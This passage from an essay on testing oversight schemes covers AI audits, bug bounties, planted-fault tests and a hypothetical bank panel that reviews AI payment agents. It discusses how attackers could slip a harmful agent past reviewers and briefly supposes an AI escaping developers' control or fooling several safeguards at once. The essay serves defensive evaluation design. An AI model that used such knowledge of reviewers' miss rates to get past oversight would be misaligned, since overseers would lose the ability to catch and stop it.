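If Wallsten is right, an oversight pilot's survival is poor evidence that it works. But supporters could also keep a good pilot alive. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees and investors had a lot to lose from the board's decision, and hardly anyone had built a business or a career on the board's independence. A company would find it harder to abandon an inconvenient evaluation scheme if insurers, customers and auditors depended on it.

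### Audits that have not yet begun

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of how it meets the Accord.

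Illinois has gone further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). A company can't drop this requirement by revising its own policy, although it can lobby for an amendment or challenge the law in court.

Neither duty has a track record yet. The Gujarat trial suggests it will matter who chooses the auditors and whether anyone repeats their tests. The first reports may deal mostly with paperwork that is easy to correct. They will be much more informative if an auditor objects to a model that a company is about to release.

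## How to design a pilot that predicts more

The six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors could test their arrangements before relying on them. A test could reveal much more than the grants panel's quiet year did, but only if its organisers try to make the auditors fail.

### Raising the stakes in steps

The organisers can start with small sums, raise them tenfold at a time, and check at each step whether decisions get worse. That way they never have to predict more than one step ahead, and they limit how much a mistake can cost while they are still learning.

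Switzerland limits its trials of electronic voting in a similar way. No more than 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's may vote online, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-voting* (2022). Swiss citizens abroad and voters with disabilities don't count towards these limits.

In March 2026 the canton of Basel City could not open its electronic ballot box, which held 2,048 votes. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked. The voters lost their vote, but the authorities did not expect this to change any result, because so few people had voted online. The legal limits on e-voting did little to keep that number small, since nearly all of those voters lived abroad and were exempt.

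Basel suspended its online voting trial until the end of 2026, and according to Swissinfo, prosecutors found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) lists five other cantons that want to expand online voting. Because each canton runs its own trial, one could stop without forcing the others to stop.

A patient attacker may still hold back until the last step. Organisers can get around this by paying people who gain nothing from waiting.

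### Paying people to defeat the mechanism

If nobody attacks the system during a pilot, the prize may simply have been too small to make an attack worthwhile. Organisers can offer a prize of their own, as software companies do with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security faults. The size of the prize matters if better-paid people find different faults.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's July 2024 increase in rewards, which raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 after more than ten years without much change. Over the next six months, the average payment per bug was 177% higher than before, and the number of bugs per month was 37% higher. Dividing 37 by 177 gives an elasticity of about 0.21, so outsiders generally responded weakly to the extra money.

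Bug hunters responded far more strongly in Google's most sensitive services, where the top reward had tripled. Reported bugs there rose from roughly one every three months to more than three a month, an elasticity of 7.24. The 95% confidence interval is wide (2.2 to 32.4) because there were so few of these bugs, but even its low end is ten times the overall elasticity.

The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Experienced participants also found more bugs in the sensitive services. If oversight works the same way, organisers who offer $500 for breaking a panel and get no reports have learned little about what a $50,000 prize would bring.

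Google didn't assign the rewards at random, so something else may have contributed to the rise. Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant rise, which makes a general trend less likely. But Wang and colleagues can't rule out that the software contained more bugs, and they don't know whether Google's own engineers would have found the bugs anyway.

Since 2024, according to SecurityWeek, AI tools have produced a surge of bug reports that has overwhelmed some organisations, and one well-known programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, has stopped accepting new submissions. A panel that invited anyone to attack it would need staff to sort through the attempts.

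Paid attacks can also give a rough estimate of the attack threshold. Suppose ten teams each spend $20,000 worth of time trying to get a bad application past the grants panel, and one succeeds. The threshold is then about $20,000 ÷ 0.1, or $200,000. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the threshold could be as low as $45,000 or as high as $8 million. A $20 million programme is above even the highest of these estimates.

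### Planting faults to count the misses

When a panel reviews real applications, the organisers see what it rejects but may never learn which of its approvals were mistakes. If they submit fake applications with known faults, they can count how many get through.

Investigators at GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, tested the bodies that license radioactive materials by setting up three fictitious companies and applying for licences (*Nuclear Security*, 2016). Officials refused two of the applications after visiting the sites. In the third case, an official accepted the company's assurances without examining key parts of the business, and the company got its licence.

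After a single miss exposed a weakness, the US regulator began retraining officials, and in 2019 it updated its guidance to require a site visit for every unknown applicant. But one miss in three tests is almost useless for estimating how often fake companies succeed, because the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 91%. A pilot meant to measure a miss rate needs dozens of planted faults.

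### Testing the version that people will actually use

Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List, the economists who gave five reasons why effects shrink as programmes grow, recommend designing trials around those reasons. An ordinary trial compares a programme run under ideal conditions with no programme. In Issues in Science and Technology, they propose "Option C" thinking, which means asking before the trial why the idea would fail at scale and then testing it under those conditions. The simplest form, according to VoxDev, is to add a scalable version to the trial alongside the "best case" version.

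List and his colleagues could have hired only outstanding teachers for the preschool they opened near Chicago. Thousands of schools could never do the same, so the researchers recruited the kind of teachers who would normally apply to such a district. These included a few outstanding ones, so they could also see how the curriculum did at its best.

Engineers skipped this step for a smart thermostat meant to save energy by adjusting itself when people were out. When companies sold it widely, the savings didn't appear because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. A trial in which ordinary customers chose their own settings could have shown this before launch.

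Keeping the ideal version in the trial also helps. If the researchers in Kenya had studied contract teachers only in the ministry's schools, they might have concluded that the contracts were useless, when the problem seems to have been the employer.

For oversight, Option C means that the panel already has the staff, pay and deadlines it will have later, and is already run by the organisation that will run it then. Even a careful test can leave out these conditions, as one in Switzerland did. In July 2026 hackers spent almost three weeks attacking an exact copy of the voting system built by the postal company Swiss Post. According to *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026), they sent in 85 reports, of which the company confirmed six, none of them critical. The most serious of the six could have made the voting server unavailable but could not have compromised votes.

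That is good evidence about the software. In Basel, however, the authorities blamed the canton's own access to the ballot box, not Swiss Post's system. A full rehearsal by local officials might reveal that they could lose the ability to open the real ballot box, which hackers attacking a copy of the software wouldn't discover.

Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge that Option C trials cost more. They also worry that officials will give the larger budgets to famous professors at elite institutions, because a failure is easier to defend when someone famous ran the trial.

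### Running for long enough, and doing it again

The nurses in Udaipur took more than six months to learn how to get around their time clocks, so a shorter trial would have overstated how well the clocks worked. A short trial can also understate the benefits of something new if people are slow to learn how to use it.

This may have happened in an eight-week trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out basic laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. AI models had already outscored most experts on written biology tests, but they didn't significantly increase the share of novices who completed the three core tasks. The best estimate was that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible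 range of 0.75 to 2.6. About 40% of participants never showed the AI a picture of their work, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes.

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, drew lessons from this in a February 2026 post for METR. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a long trial for each one. Righetti proposes that companies keep running fast benchmarks on every model, while separate teams run randomised trials perhaps twice a year to check what the scores mean in practice.

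The proposal applies only if a release decision is meaningfully reversible. A company that keeps its model's weights private can still tighten the safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He excludes irreversible releases and cases where too much could go wrong between trials. This is close to Christiano's definition of low stakes, with the time between trials as the delay before anyone can correct a mistake.

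Skilled people are harder to find than money, according to METR, since this trial took four people's full attention for over a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, and adding another AI model to such a trial is straightforward.

The organisers could likewise test an oversight panel on two schedules. They could run a quick test with planted faults every week and stage an attack twice a year to check whether a good score on planted faults means that the panel can withstand a real opponent.

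### A panel that reviews AI agents

Imagine a bank whose staff want to use AI agents that can make payments. Three employees review each request, looking at what the agent will do, which accounts it can reach and how it performed in tests. The bank eventually wants to let an agent pay out up to $500,000 before a person has to approve more. It tries out the panel in three six-month stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
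|---|---|---|---|
| Most an agent can pay out before a person checks | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Prize for getting a harmful agent approved | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Planted faults | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Genuine requests | about 1,140 | about 1,140 | about 1,140 |

At each stage, the prize equals what a thief could steal, but agents submitted by paid attackers run only on a copy of the payment system. An attack that costs $50,000 and works one time in five would win an average of $1,000 at the first stage, $10,000 at the second and $100,000 at the third, so prizes alone would make it worth trying only at the third stage. To learn about such attacks sooner, the bank also pays one professional team's costs at every stage.

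The 60 planted faults come in six kinds, ten of each. In one kind, the request is for access to accounts the agent doesn't need. In another, the request includes test results copied from a different agent. The panel knows that about one request in twenty is fake, but not which ones. Somebody outside the bank keeps the list of fakes and counts how many the panel misses.

Before the first stage, the bank writes down and publishes this rule:

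- **Expand** to the next stage, or to regular use after stage 3, if the panel misses at most three planted faults and no more than two of the same kind, every paid attack fails, and the panel refuses no more than 10% of sound requests.
- **Stop** if the panel misses nine or more planted faults, or if a real agent causes a loss above the stage's limit.
- **Otherwise**, fix what went wrong and repeat the stage once with new faults. Stop if the panel doesn't qualify to expand the second time.

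Without the limit on refusals, a panel could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Writing the rule in advance makes it harder for staff who have come to depend on their agents to argue later for a looser standard. The bank allows only one repeat because a bad panel that could keep trying would eventually pass by luck.

Suppose the panel misses 3 of the 60 faults in stage 1. Its observed miss rate is 5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 13.9%. This is good evidence that the panel isn't hopeless at catching faults of these kinds, because a panel with a true miss rate of 15% would miss three or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. The standard would also hold back some decent panels, since one with a true miss rate of 5% would miss four or more about 35% of the time. Even if a panel missed none, the 3/n bound would leave miss rates of up to about 5% plausible.

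The average miss rate could hide a weakness against one kind of fault. If all three misses were of the same kind, the panel missed 30% of those faults, and chance alone would produce that pattern only about 2% of the time. An attacker who discovered the weakness would have an even chance of succeeding within two attempts, so the rule limits misses of a single kind.

The result wouldn't show how well the panel handles repeated attempts either. At a 5% miss rate, an attacker who can make 14 independent attempts has a 51% chance of getting at least one through. At a 13.9% miss rate, five attempts give a similar chance. The bank can easily reduce this risk by barring anyone from submitting the same agent more than twice, which lowers the chance to about 10% at a 5% miss rate.

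The bank also can't learn from this score about faults that nobody thought to plant. Real faults may be much rarer than one in twenty, and reviewers who rarely see one may become less alert. The fake requests come from invented colleagues, so the panel never has to refuse an impatient chief executive.

### Weak attackers, real victims and harms nobody can stage

A paid attacker may be weaker than a real one. Wang and colleagues mention that brokers who buy ways of breaking into software tend to offer far more than bug bounties do, although for a narrower range of faults. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* presents a model in which bounties persuade some hackers who might otherwise have attacked to cooperate. If the model is right, that is some reason to think paid attackers resemble real ones, but the hackers who can earn most from crime are the least likely to sign up.

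Paid attackers may be weaker than real ones, but organisers can compensate by giving them advantages that a real attacker would have to work for. Swiss Post offered up to €230,000 for a fault and removed the outermost layer of protection for some tests, so that selected hackers could examine the system in more depth. The bank could show its paid team the panel's guidelines and past decisions. If the team still fails, a stronger attacker without that help may fail too, though nobody can be sure how much strength the extra access makes up for.

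Realistic stakes can also be unethical. It would be wrong to expose customers to a $500,000 theft just to test a panel. But organisers can fund a real prize for the attacker and run the attack on a copy of the system, so that customers lose nothing. Deceiving the panel is easier to justify if its members have agreed in advance to unannounced tests, possibly including fake bribes. The pressures on the panel are harder to reproduce, because it would be unethical to threaten a reviewer's career as an experiment.

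Some harms can't be staged, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control or a company shutting down its overseer when billions are at stake. Organisers can still test the steps that would lead to them. The bank can check whether the panel notices an agent asking for too much access, whether the payments team notices the agent misusing that access, and whether anyone can switch the agent off within ten minutes.

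If each of the three safeguards fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But an AI system capable enough to fool the panel might also fool the payments team, so the true risk could be much higher. If a mistaken decision would be irreversible and nobody can test the safeguards together, the best response is not to let the panel make that decision, however well it has done with $500,000 at stake.
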